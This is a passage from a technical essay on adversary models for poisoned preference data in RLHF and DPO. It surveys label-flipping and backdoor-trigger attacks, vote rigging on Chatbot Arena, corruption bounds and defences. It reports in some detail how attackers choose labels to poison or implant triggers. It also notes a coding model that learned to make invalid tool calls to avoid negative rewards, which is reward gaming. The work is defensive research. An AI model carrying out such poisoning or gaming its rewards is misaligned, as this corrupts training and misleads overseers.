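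More detailed knowledge of the learner did not help the attacker further. Pathmanathan and colleagues also filtered the high-scoring comparisons by the direction of their gradients. On Mistral 7B with 1% of the data poisoned, the extra filter reduced the attack's score on the reward-model measure from 4.57 to 2.82.

Knowing which model the developer will train could matter more. Among the top 0.5% of comparisons, the choices for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, compared with the 0.5% expected by chance. The choices for Llama 2 7B hardly overlapped with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared only the lists of choices, so these figures don't measure how well an attack planned on the wrong model would work.

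Using extra knowledge to choose which comparisons to poison can also make an attack easier to detect. Filtering out the 10% of comparisons that were easiest for the model removed about 60% of the poisoned ones when the attacker had chosen them by score, but a much smaller share when the attacker had chosen them at random.

**Reward models.** An earlier study, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), found no such consistent advantage. It used the same dataset and simulated annotators who write prompts with a trigger and mark the more harmful answer as better. It compared choosing comparisons at random with using an "oracle" that picks those with the largest gap in harmfulness, according to a reward model trained on honest labels. Without poisoning, the reward model preferred the safer answer in 73% of test pairs that contained the trigger. The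 table shows this accuracy after poisoning, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Share of data poisoned | Random choice | Oracle choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% |

The oracle did worse than random selection at 0.5%, clearly better at 3%, and about the same at 5%. After poisoning the reward model, the attack also had to affect the language model trained with it. The language model became harmful only when about 5% of the data was false, unless the attacker kept to a single topic or the developer trained for longer. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that these two stages of training make classical RLHF harder to attack efficiently than DPO.

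*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests an attacker who can flip labels but not change any text. The attacker tries to make a reward model score one chosen answer above or below the others, which is a narrower goal than general harmfulness. On a safety dataset of 30,000 comparisons, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, succeeded every time. A language model trained with the poisoned reward model chose the target answer in 93% of cases with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5%, compared with less than 1% without an attack. The researchers ran this last experiment only once because of its cost.

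The attacker in this experiment knew the whole dataset and used a simple rule: flip the comparisons whose losing answers most resembled the target. The dataset contains many identical answers, so a few flips could change most of the evidence about the target. In simulated robot control, Wu and colleagues could also test a more complex method, which calculates how each flip would change the trained reward model. This method was the best attack overall, but simple rules did about as well when the attacker could flip only 1% to 5% of the labels.

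The running example has the same share of false labels, 0.3%. But if tasks were assigned at random, its six raters would receive only about three of the 90 comparisons, so this attack needs someone with access to many more of them, such as a vendor.

Wu and colleagues also define an attacker with partial data, who knows only a subset of the comparisons and can flip only those. An experiment with this attacker can't separate the effect of knowing less from the effect of having fewer labels to choose from, because both change together.

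### Ordinary users and attackers who write the answers

Hillel and colleagues compare an ordinary user with a privileged attacker who inserts finished examples into the training data. Both want a 7-billion-parameter model to assert that an invented animal exists, and both supply 200 of 2,000 training examples. Neither uses the model's weights, and only the privileged attacker writes the answers.

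Before training, the model chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice tests. The privileged attacker raised this to 97%. The user raised it to 51%, or 65% when the prompts included the test question. The difference of 32 to 46 percentage points measures the effect of being able to write answers, so it is weak evidence of the value of knowledge.

Not having access to the weights was a small obstacle for the user, who could prompt the model to write the false statement itself and then only had to approve of it. With suitable prompts, GPT-5 wrote the statement in 43% of attempts, and the two smaller models did so in 47% and 68%.

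The gap was much wider when the model had to answer in its own words. The privileged attacker still succeeded in 93% of tests. The user had no visible effect even with 2,000 false examples out of 5,000, and succeeded in only 16% of tests with 5,000 out of 10,000. Insecure code was an exception, since 200 examples were enough to make the model write it in 60% of open-ended tests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen a habit the model already has than introduce a new fact.

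These results come from KTO, which trains on approval and disapproval of single answers. For DPO, Hillel and colleagues report 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended ones. They call this comparable to KTO, but both figures are far below 51% or 65%.

In a test with false financial news, adding 100 false examples to 10,000 ordinary ones raised how often the model chose the false headline in multiple-choice tests from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of false examples rather than their share. The log-linear model seems to contradict this, because if the developer in the earlier example collected 10,000 labels on answers A and B instead of 1,000, the attacker would need 1,000 flips instead of 100.

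The two results are compatible because the extra labels in that example concern the same two answers. The ordinary feedback in the news experiment came from a general dataset, so most of it was unrelated to the false headline. Labels on unrelated features don't counteract the attack in the log-linear model either.

All the models trained in these experiments had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models. Rando and Tramèr found the 7 and 13 billion parameter models equally vulnerable, but that range is too narrow to predict how vulnerable much larger models would be. Hillel and colleagues cite 2025 work by Souly and others, which found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow.

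### Vote history and public scores on Chatbot Arena

Simulations of Chatbot Arena come closest to varying only the attacker's knowledge. On this website, a visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to all votes and ranks the models. The votes are used to rank models instead of training them, but they are the same kind of label as in RLHF. The site has also published many real votes.

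A visitor who can recognize the models behind the answers is an action-adaptive adversary. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple word counts identified a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy in most cases. In its simulations, the attacker votes only when it recognizes the target model. To lift one model from second place to first, the attacker had to enter about 45,000 prompts to cast the 696 votes needed. Chatbot Arena said it knew of no real attempt of this kind, and it worked with the researchers on countermeasures.

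Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, show that the attacker can also use the other prompts. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote against a close rival can help the target even if the target is not one of the two models. The simulations replay about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models and compare three attackers:

- The first votes only when the target appears.
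- The second votes every time and knows only the public scores.
- The third votes every time and also has the full vote history, so it can recalculate all scores before each vote.

The difference between the first two is the gain from using every vote, and the difference between the last two is the gain from knowing the history. The table shows how many places the target rose. The last row averages the results for four target models on a smaller leaderboard.

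| Simulation | Target's votes only | Every vote, public scores | Every vote, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 models, 100,000 votes by other users | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 129 models, half of the pairs unrecognized | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 129 models, target never appears | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 25 models, about 23,000 past votes | 1.75 | 2.75 | 5.25 |

On the large leaderboard, using every vote gained the attacker four to six places, while using the history of past votes gained at most two and sometimes made the attack less effective. Min and colleagues explain that errors in recognizing models accumulate when an attacker keeps updating its calculations with its own past votes. An attacker who relies on the original public scores avoids this problem.

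On the small leaderboard, knowing the vote history gained the attacker 2.5 places, and using every vote gained only one. This understates the gain from using every vote, because the experimenters assumed that the first attacker always recognized the target, while the other two had to rely on an imperfect classifier. With only 23,000 past votes, the attacker's own votes probably also shift the scores more, which makes exact recalculation more useful. The same may be true of a new preference dataset.

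The simulations also measure how much recognizing the current pair helps an attacker. This knowledge distinguishes an action-adaptive adversary from a history-adaptive one. When the share of unrecognized pairs rose from 10% to 50%, the gain fell from five places to two for the first attacker, from eight to six for the attacker with public scores, and from eight to four for the attacker with the full history.

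Extra knowledge made the attack easier to detect, as it did with informed poisoning of DPO. A statistical test for unusual voting detected the attacker who had the full history but had difficulty detecting the one who used only public scores.

### Whether the training order matters

An operator who controls training also knows the order in which the learner processes the labels. Knowing the order cannot help against a Bradley-Terry fit to all votes at once, because the result doesn't depend on it. It also doesn't help against the log-linear DPO of Yang and colleagues if training runs to completion, because their loss has a single minimum and training reaches it in any order.

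The order of labels matters when a learner updates after each label and never revisits it. According to Min and colleagues, Chatbot Arena originally used such a method, online Elo scoring. After each vote, the winner's score rises and the loser's falls, by more when the result is less expected. Suppose two models start with equal scores, each wins 100 of their 200 encounters, and a score can change by at most 4 points per vote. If the first model wins its 100 encounters before losing the rest, it ends about 160 points behind. In the reverse order, it ends about 160 points ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit would rate the models equally in both cases. An attacker who knows when the final scores are due could therefore gain by voting late.

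Language models fall between these cases, because developers usually train them for a few passes and stop before the loss reaches a minimum. The poisoning experiments vary the length of training but not its order. In the study by Pathmanathan and colleagues, the informed attacker's rating at 0.5% rose from 2.09 after two passes to 3.42 after five, while the random attacker's rose only from 1.99 to 2.26, so knowing the data helped the attacker more when training ran longer. An attacker may also not need to know the random starting point of training, since the more elaborate method of Wu and colleagues averages its calculations over several starting points and still works. Neither result shows whether false labels do more harm early or late in a pass. A direct test would keep the same false labels and change only their position.

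The table compares the gains from each kind of knowledge. Its last two rows give the gains from extra powers.

| What the attacker has | Measured or proven gain | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's weights during training | none in log-linear DPO (Yang and colleagues) | an attacker who watches a language model train |
| A copy trained on the honest data | four to eight times fewer labels with a trigger, two times fewer without (Pathmanathan and colleagues); no consistent gain against reward models (Rando and Tramèr) | models above 13 billion parameters |
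| The identity of the model in training | chosen comparisons overlap by 22% for one pair of models and hardly at all for the others (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | the success of an attack planned on the wrong model |
| The current pair | two to four places when unrecognized pairs fall from 50% to 10% (Min and colleagues) | the same comparison in RLHF |
| The full history of votes | between a loss of two places and a gain of 2.5 (Min and colleagues) | raters who see part of the history |
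| The order of training | none for a complete Bradley-Terry or log-linear fit; large for online Elo scores | the same false labels in different positions |
| Power to write the answers | 32 to 46 percentage points in multiple-choice tests (Hillel and colleagues) | the same comparison under DPO |
| Power to use every vote | one to six places (Min and colleagues) | indirect effects of labels on a reward model |

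## Choosing, weakening and checking the assumption for four pipelines

A developer can choose an adversary model in four steps. They write down the order of events in the rating process, list what each party can change, pick a corruption count that they can limit with evidence, and only then look for a theorem. The table applies these steps to four pipelines. T is the number of comparisons or ratings, d is the number of features, κ is the smallest slope of the preference curve, and α is the share of false labels.

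| Pipeline | Best-fitting adversary | What to count | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset, randomly assigned raters | oblivious, flips labels only | share of falsified labels | sampling error plus a term in √α, or in α with uniform coverage |
| One dataset, one vendor | sample-adaptive | share of entries altered anywhere in the file | the same for labels, larger for altered text |
| Repeated rounds, same paid raters | action-adaptive | falsified labels (C) over all rounds | (d√T + dC)/κ |
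| Continuous feedback from users | action-adaptive, writes its own prompts | false ratings aimed at one behaviour | d√T + dC, rarely informative |

### One dataset from randomly assigned raters

These raters get randomly assigned comparisons, and nobody trains on the labels until collection ends. The six raters' rule about a company depends only on the comparison on the screen, so they are oblivious adversaries who can only flip labels.

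Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove bounds for false labels in both RLHF and DPO. Their attacker inspects the whole dataset before choosing which labels to change, so the bounds also cover raters who see less. For RLHF with n labels, the learned policy's average loss is of order

√(dv) × (√α + √(d/n)) / κ

where v measures how well the data cover the target policy's behaviour and is 1 when they cover it well. Take ten features, v = 1 and reward differences of at most 2, which makes κ 0.105. With 300 false labels among 100,000, the corruption term is 1.65 and the sampling term 0.30. The total of 1.95 is barely below the largest possible loss of 2. With 3,000 false labels the total is 5.5, which guarantees nothing.

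The bound improves under uniform coverage, when the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. It is then of order (α + 1/√n)/(κξ), where ξ is at most 0.1 for ten features. With ξ at 0.1, this expression equals 0.59 for 300 false labels and 3.2 for 3,000. With or without uniform coverage, the developer has a guarantee only if they can justify assuming no more than 300 false labels.

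An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with a cap on the size of its weights achieves the second bound, so the developer doesn't have to know α or discard any labels. According to Zhou and colleagues, DPO requires comparisons that cover every policy it could learn, whereas RLHF with a cautious choice of policy requires them to cover only the target policy.

Specifying exactly what raters can change also helps. Mandal and colleagues allow the attacker to rewrite answers as well as labels, and under comparable coverage their loss grows with the fourth root of the corrupted share. When that share is 0.3%, the fourth root is about four times the square root.

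The oblivious assumption would be wrong if raters could skip tasks after reading them, or if the platform sent certain topics to certain raters. If they could choose their tasks, the six raters could take all 600 comparisons on a topic instead of the roughly 18 they would get by chance.

### One dataset from one vendor

A vendor that delivers the whole file can read every entry before altering any, which makes it sample-adaptive. Zhou and colleagues' bounds still apply to flipped labels, because α counts false labels wherever the vendor puts them. If the vendor can also rewrite answers, the developer needs Mandal and colleagues' bounds. Zhou and colleagues report a mistake in the original proof for uniform coverage and argue that the correct bound has an additional factor of 1/κ, which is 9.5 in the running example.

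The harder problem is the budget, because nothing in this pipeline stops the vendor from altering all 100,000 labels. The developer has to get a limit from outside the pipeline, usually from labels they trust. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) shows that a small trusted set can make accurate learning possible even when most of the data is untrusted. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) uses a trusted reference set to combine data from several sources, and its method succeeded even when more than half of the data was corrupted. But a single vendor is only one source, and the rater names in its file can't reliably divide it into several, because a vendor that falsifies labels can falsify names too.

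Privacy measures can make a dishonest vendor more harmful. Zhou and colleagues study randomized response, which hides each rater's true answer by flipping labels with a known probability. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1), it flips 27% of labels, and the learner corrects for this by scaling up the remaining signal by a factor of 2.16. If raters lie before the noise is added, the corruption term stays the same. If the vendor edits labels afterwards, the correction also magnifies the false labels, and the corruption term grows by the same factor.

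The vendor model assumes too strong an adversary if the only suspect is an employee with access to part of the file. A vendor that can leave out comparisons is a greater threat than the model allows for, because a bound for flipped labels doesn't cover missing comparisons.

### Repeated rounds with the same paid raters

Raters who return for each round are action-adaptive because they read the current answers before judging them. The developer should therefore count falsified labels over the whole project. For 300 falsified labels and ten features, Di and colleagues' bound was 58,700 out of a possible 400,000.

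The figure of 300 is harder to defend here than in a single collection because raters can change their behaviour between rounds. Suppose the developer collects ten rounds of 10,000 comparisons and checks only the first closely. The six raters handle 300 comparisons in that round and falsify 30, so the developer projects 300 across all ten rounds. But the raters falsify everything from the second round onwards, and C reaches 2,730. An algorithm set for 300 then has no useful guarantee, while one set for 2,730 would have a bound of about 290,000. A developer who can't check every round should therefore set the algorithm for all 3,000 comparisons the six raters handle, which raises the bound to about 316,000.

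If the rounds compare a fixed set of ten model versions instead of answers to changing prompts, the exposed-round count gives a more useful bound, about 7,800 out of 30,000. In either case, the choice of adversary would be wrong if someone could edit the stored labels between rounds, because that person would see the collected data before editing it.

### Continuous feedback from users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the AI coding company Cursor uses such a pipeline to train its Composer model on interactions with real users. Cursor collects billions of tokens from the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version before release. The cycle takes about five hours. For its code-completion model, Tab, Cursor reported taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data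 for the next step.

A user of such a product writes the prompt and reads the answer before responding, so the user is action-adaptive. A five-hour cycle also lets an attacker test the effect of false feedback the same day. The bound of He and colleagues for numerical scores, d√T + dC, allows prompts that depend on earlier rounds, but it is rarely informative because the developer has no firm limit on C when anyone can open an account.

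The developer should count the false ratings aimed at one behaviour rather than measure their share of all feedback, since Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of false examples. Routine tests before a release offer little protection. In the same experiments, the model's score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% before training to 62.9% after the privileged attacker had taught it a false fact. A developer needs separate tests for the claims and habits that an attacker might want to plant.

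This model of the user would be wrong if the developer inferred rewards from behaviour and treated each one as a simple click, because a user who deletes good code may send several false signals at once. Filters can also distort the rewards. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward.

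### Whether to assume the strongest adversary every time

The main argument for always assuming the strongest adversary is that a developer can't know what has leaked. 科技迷M reports that Mercor required Katya, the writer described earlier, to install monitoring software on her computer. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) reports an accusation that Scale AI spied on AI trainers. A vendor with such software might see work that raters do on the developer's own platform. A theorem that assumes the attacker knows everything still holds after a leak. Hiding the data may not help much either, since Blanc and Valiant proved that secrecy adds little robustness when the learner can collect many more examples.

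Opponents reply that such attackers are unrealistic. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of data poisoning, accepts worst-case models as useful for testing a system but finds that they often don't represent real attackers. It considers it more realistic to assume that attackers control a small fraction of the data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) supports this view with experiments in federated learning, in which many devices or organizations train one model without pooling their data. Under realistic limits, poisoned data had no effect on systems with up to a hundred participating organizations, even when the system simply averaged their updates.

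That result doesn't carry over to preference data, where Hillel and colleagues changed a model with a few hundred ratings from an ordinary user. Relying on failed attacks is also a problem. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) points out that researchers had tried few attacks adapted to the defence being tested, so they knew little about where those defences would fail.

A second objection, that strong assumptions produce useless bounds, does not hold for most of these pipelines, where the bounds are useless because of the budget. When prompts change from round to round, nobody has proved a smaller bound against a weaker adversary, so assuming that raters see the current answers does not make the best proven bound any larger. The same is true of the bounds by Zhou and colleagues for a single collection. Assuming extra knowledge makes the bound larger mainly when the learner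 chooses at random from a fixed set of options, and there the developer can calculate both bounds and use the smaller. The developer also learns from a useless bound that they have no guarantee, which a convenient assumption would conceal.

The most serious objection is that a defence can discard the labels of honest people with unusual views. Mandal and colleagues' trimmed fit discards the labels to which the reward model assigns the lowest probability. If the developer assumes 3,000 false labels and only 300 exist, at least 2,700 of the discarded labels are honest. Where most people agree, the honest labels most likely to be discarded are those of the minority who disagree. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can reflect different values, and cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* hypothesises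 that averaging differing judgements makes reward models overconfident on the questions where people disagree.

Those who favor assuming the strongest adversary can answer that this harm comes from a large budget and a particular method. The capped fit discards nothing, and a developer can trim 300 labels while assuming an attacker who has read the whole file. This answer is convincing about the attacker's knowledge, but it implies that a safety margin in the budget does some harm.

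A developer should therefore assume that attackers know a lot, because this usually has little downside. The developer should also describe precisely what attackers can change and base their assumed budget on evidence. Overestimating what attackers know can't make up for underestimating their budget.

### Design choices that take information away from raters

Random assignment does the most to support a small budget. It limits six raters to 3,000 comparisons they didn't choose and keeps them from concentrating on a rare topic. *A Data Prism* (2017) also relies on random assignment. Each worker judges a random subset of items, and the number of verified answers the learner needs doesn't grow with the number of items. Random assignment fails if the vendor does the assigning, if raters can return tasks they don't want, or if one person holds many accounts. OpenAI's Project Lily comes close to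 random assignment because contractors pick a task before they see the prompt.

Hiding the model's identity, as Katya's managers did, supports the assumption that raters don't know the learner's state. It also makes it harder for raters to check later releases for the effect of their labels. Raters remain action-adaptive because they still read the current answers. The secrecy fails if the answers reveal which model wrote them, as they usually did on Chatbot Arena.

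A developer can also wait until a batch of labels is complete before training on any of them. If the answers in the batch already exist, the batch is a small one-off dataset, and raters can react to the learner only between batches. Cursor's training cycle uses large batches, mainly because the feedback is noisy. The corruption budget needs care because false labels can be unevenly spread across batches. With ten batches of 10,000 comparisons, the six raters could put all 300 false labels into one batch, making it 3% false even though the whole dataset is only 0.3% false.

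If two independent pools of raters label the same comparisons, a malicious group in one pool can't control both labels. In MultiPref, a public research dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each of the 10,461 comparisons. At a commercial vendor, other people reviewed Katya's work, but they worked for the same pipeline and were not an independent pool. The method fails if someone has accounts in both pools or if raters in both use the same chatbot. It is also expensive. When one answer's reward is higher by 1, two honest raters disagree 39% of the time, so a developer who asks for a third label after every disagreement will often pay for one when both raters were honest.

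Weighted votes can help when the pools are not separate. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added simulated spammers and colluders to real datasets until they supplied half of all labels. Accuracy fell under a plain majority vote, while a reweighted vote stayed more accurate. However, the simulated workers answered every task, which raters with a fixed quota can't do.

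A cap on each source's share of the labels directly supports a budget. If each of five vendors supplies 20,000 labels and only one is malicious, at most 20% of the data is exposed. That is too much for the bounds above, but the developer can compare the vendors. The cap fails if the sources overlap. Katya, for example, first came to Mercor through an advertisement by another company, Crossing Hurdles, so two recruiters may supply the same people. No developer appears to have published such a cap.

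Finally, the developer can make the random choices itself and keep the vendor from predicting them. Liu and colleagues' smaller bound for a fixed set of options no longer holds if the vendor's software makes the learner's random draws or if the vendor can predict them. The vendor also can't prepare for an audit if the developer waits until the file has arrived to pick entries at random for relabeling. There seems to be no public evidence that developers protect their random draws from vendors.

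Developers may use these measures despite the lack of evidence that they do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* finds that pipelines differ strikingly in how they select raters, validate labels and combine judgements, and that technical reports often don't give the reasons.

For some tasks, the developer can avoid the problem by scoring answers with a rule. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that a method such as GRPO, when used this way, needs no outside preference labels that an attacker could falsify. This works for code that must pass a test, but not for judging tone or tact.

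### Comparing independent pools

A developer can use a second pool to test whether the first pool's labels are false, but only if they know how much honest pools differ. Jha (2026) measured this on MultiPref in *Whose Gold?*. In the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The rate was 8.5% on a second dataset. Both rates are far above the 0.3% or even 3% of false labels in the running example.

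Overall agreement is therefore a weak test. Suppose every pair of answers has a reward difference of 1, so that two honest raters agree 60.7% of the time. If 3% of the first pool's labels are false, agreement drops by 0.64 percentage points, and the developer needs about 23,000 repeat labels to distinguish that drop from chance. If only 0.3% are false, the developer needs 2.3 million.

Comparing the pools topic by topic works much better against a vendor that concentrates its false labels. If the vendor flips 300 of 600 labels on one topic, the better answer's share drops from 73% to 23%. In a second pool of 20 honest labels, the better answer would win about 15, compared with fewer than five at the vendor's rate. Checking about 170 topics of this size takes some 3,400 labels. The check can still miss an attack on a narrower topic that isn't on the developer's list.

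The six raters are harder to catch this way. About 10,000 comparisons in the dataset include an answer that praises the company, and the raters reverse 300 of them, which lowers the share won by the praising answer from 73.1% to 71.7%. Jha found that switching between experts and crowdworkers typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 points, so a 1.4-point drop would look like an ordinary difference between pools. The developer has to compare individual raters instead, as in the batch methods described earlier.

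Correlated errors don't prove collusion either. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes methods that look for strong dependence between raters across tasks, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can also make honest raters' errors similar. Both pools should also see identical text, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that annotators in one dataset gave harm ratings up to 100 points apart to differently worded prompts with the same dangerous content.

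Some projects already check how often each worker agrees with the others. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a labelling project that removed workers who agreed with the majority of seven others less than 25% of the time. The project later admitted only workers who had reached 50% over at least 20 annotations. These thresholds caught people who hadn't read the text. But if honest raters agree with the majority 73% of the time, an otherwise honest rater who lies in a tenth of cases still agrees about 68% of the time and passes easily. An honest rater with unusual opinions could fail the stricter test.

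An AI judge is a poor substitute for a second pool of raters. All three open-weight models that Jha tested agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Swapping the order of the two answers also reversed the models' preference in 24% to 45% of cases. The developer needs at least some labels from people it trusts because, according to *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021), collusion is impossible to detect without ground-truth labels.

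These checks require data that many developers don't keep. Jha could not use two other well-known datasets, because PRISM had no item rated by more than one person and HelpSteer2 did not include the annotators' identities.

### Simulating attackers with different access

A simulation can show how much the choice of adversary matters for a particular dataset. The developer starts with labels they trust, gives each simulated attacker the same budget of 300 flips and changes only what the attacker can see or reach:

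1. The first attacker flips labels at random among the 3,000 comparisons of six randomly chosen raters.
2. The second follows a fixed rule about a topic within the same 3,000.
3. The third reads all 3,000 before choosing.
4. The fourth reads and can change all 100,000.
5. The fifth also has a copy of the model trained on honest labels.

The difference between the third and fourth attackers' results estimates how much protection random assignment provides, and the difference between the fourth and fifth estimates the value of keeping the model secret. If the second and third attackers do equally well, the developer gains little by hiding each comparison from the raters of the others. For user feedback, the developer should add an attacker who writes prompts and can rate only what the model produces.

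Single runs of poisoning experiments are noisy, so the developer should repeat each simulation with different groups of raters. The developer should also measure average quality and behaviour on the target topic. For log-linear DPO, the result of Yang and colleagues gives the effect of each flip on the training gradient in advance, so searching for harmful flips takes less computation. A successful attack proves that a certain amount of harm is possible, but a failed one is only weak evidence of safety because a better attack may exist.

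### A model statement and three errors

A robustness claim for the third pipeline could read as follows:

> This claim covers paid raters who read both answers before choosing and who may follow a common plan. They can falsify their own labels but cannot choose tasks, change text or edit stored data. The developer assumes at most 300 false labels among 100,000 over all rounds. Six of 200 raters would reach this number by falsifying a tenth of their labels. The checks so far cannot confirm a total this low, so it remains an assumption. For a reward model with ten fixed features and reward differences of at most 2, the theorem of Di and colleagues limits regret to on the order of 58,700 out of 400,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem does not cover the language model trained on those rewards, a dishonest vendor or an attack on a single rare topic. Separate simulations test those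 cases. The developer will revise the claim if raters become able to skip tasks or if more than 300 labels prove false.

A common error is to enter the share of malicious raters into a bound that takes the share of falsified labels. In the first pipeline, entering 3% instead of 0.3% raises the best bound from 0.59 to 3.2, which makes it useless. The same mistake can make a bound too low. If the six raters work faster than the others and label 2,000 comparisons each, they supply 12% of the data but are only 3% of the workforce.

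Another mistake is to choose a theorem by the name of its adversary. Zhou and colleagues use "strong" for an attacker who inspects the whole dataset first, while Di and colleagues use it for one who sees the current pair of answers.

The third error is to present a limit on average loss as protection against a targeted attack. Suppose a vendor falsifies 300 labels on a topic that makes up 0.6% of prompts, and every answer the trained model gives on that topic is then worth 1 less. The average loss is 0.006, about a hundredth of the 0.59 that the best bound for a single dataset allows.
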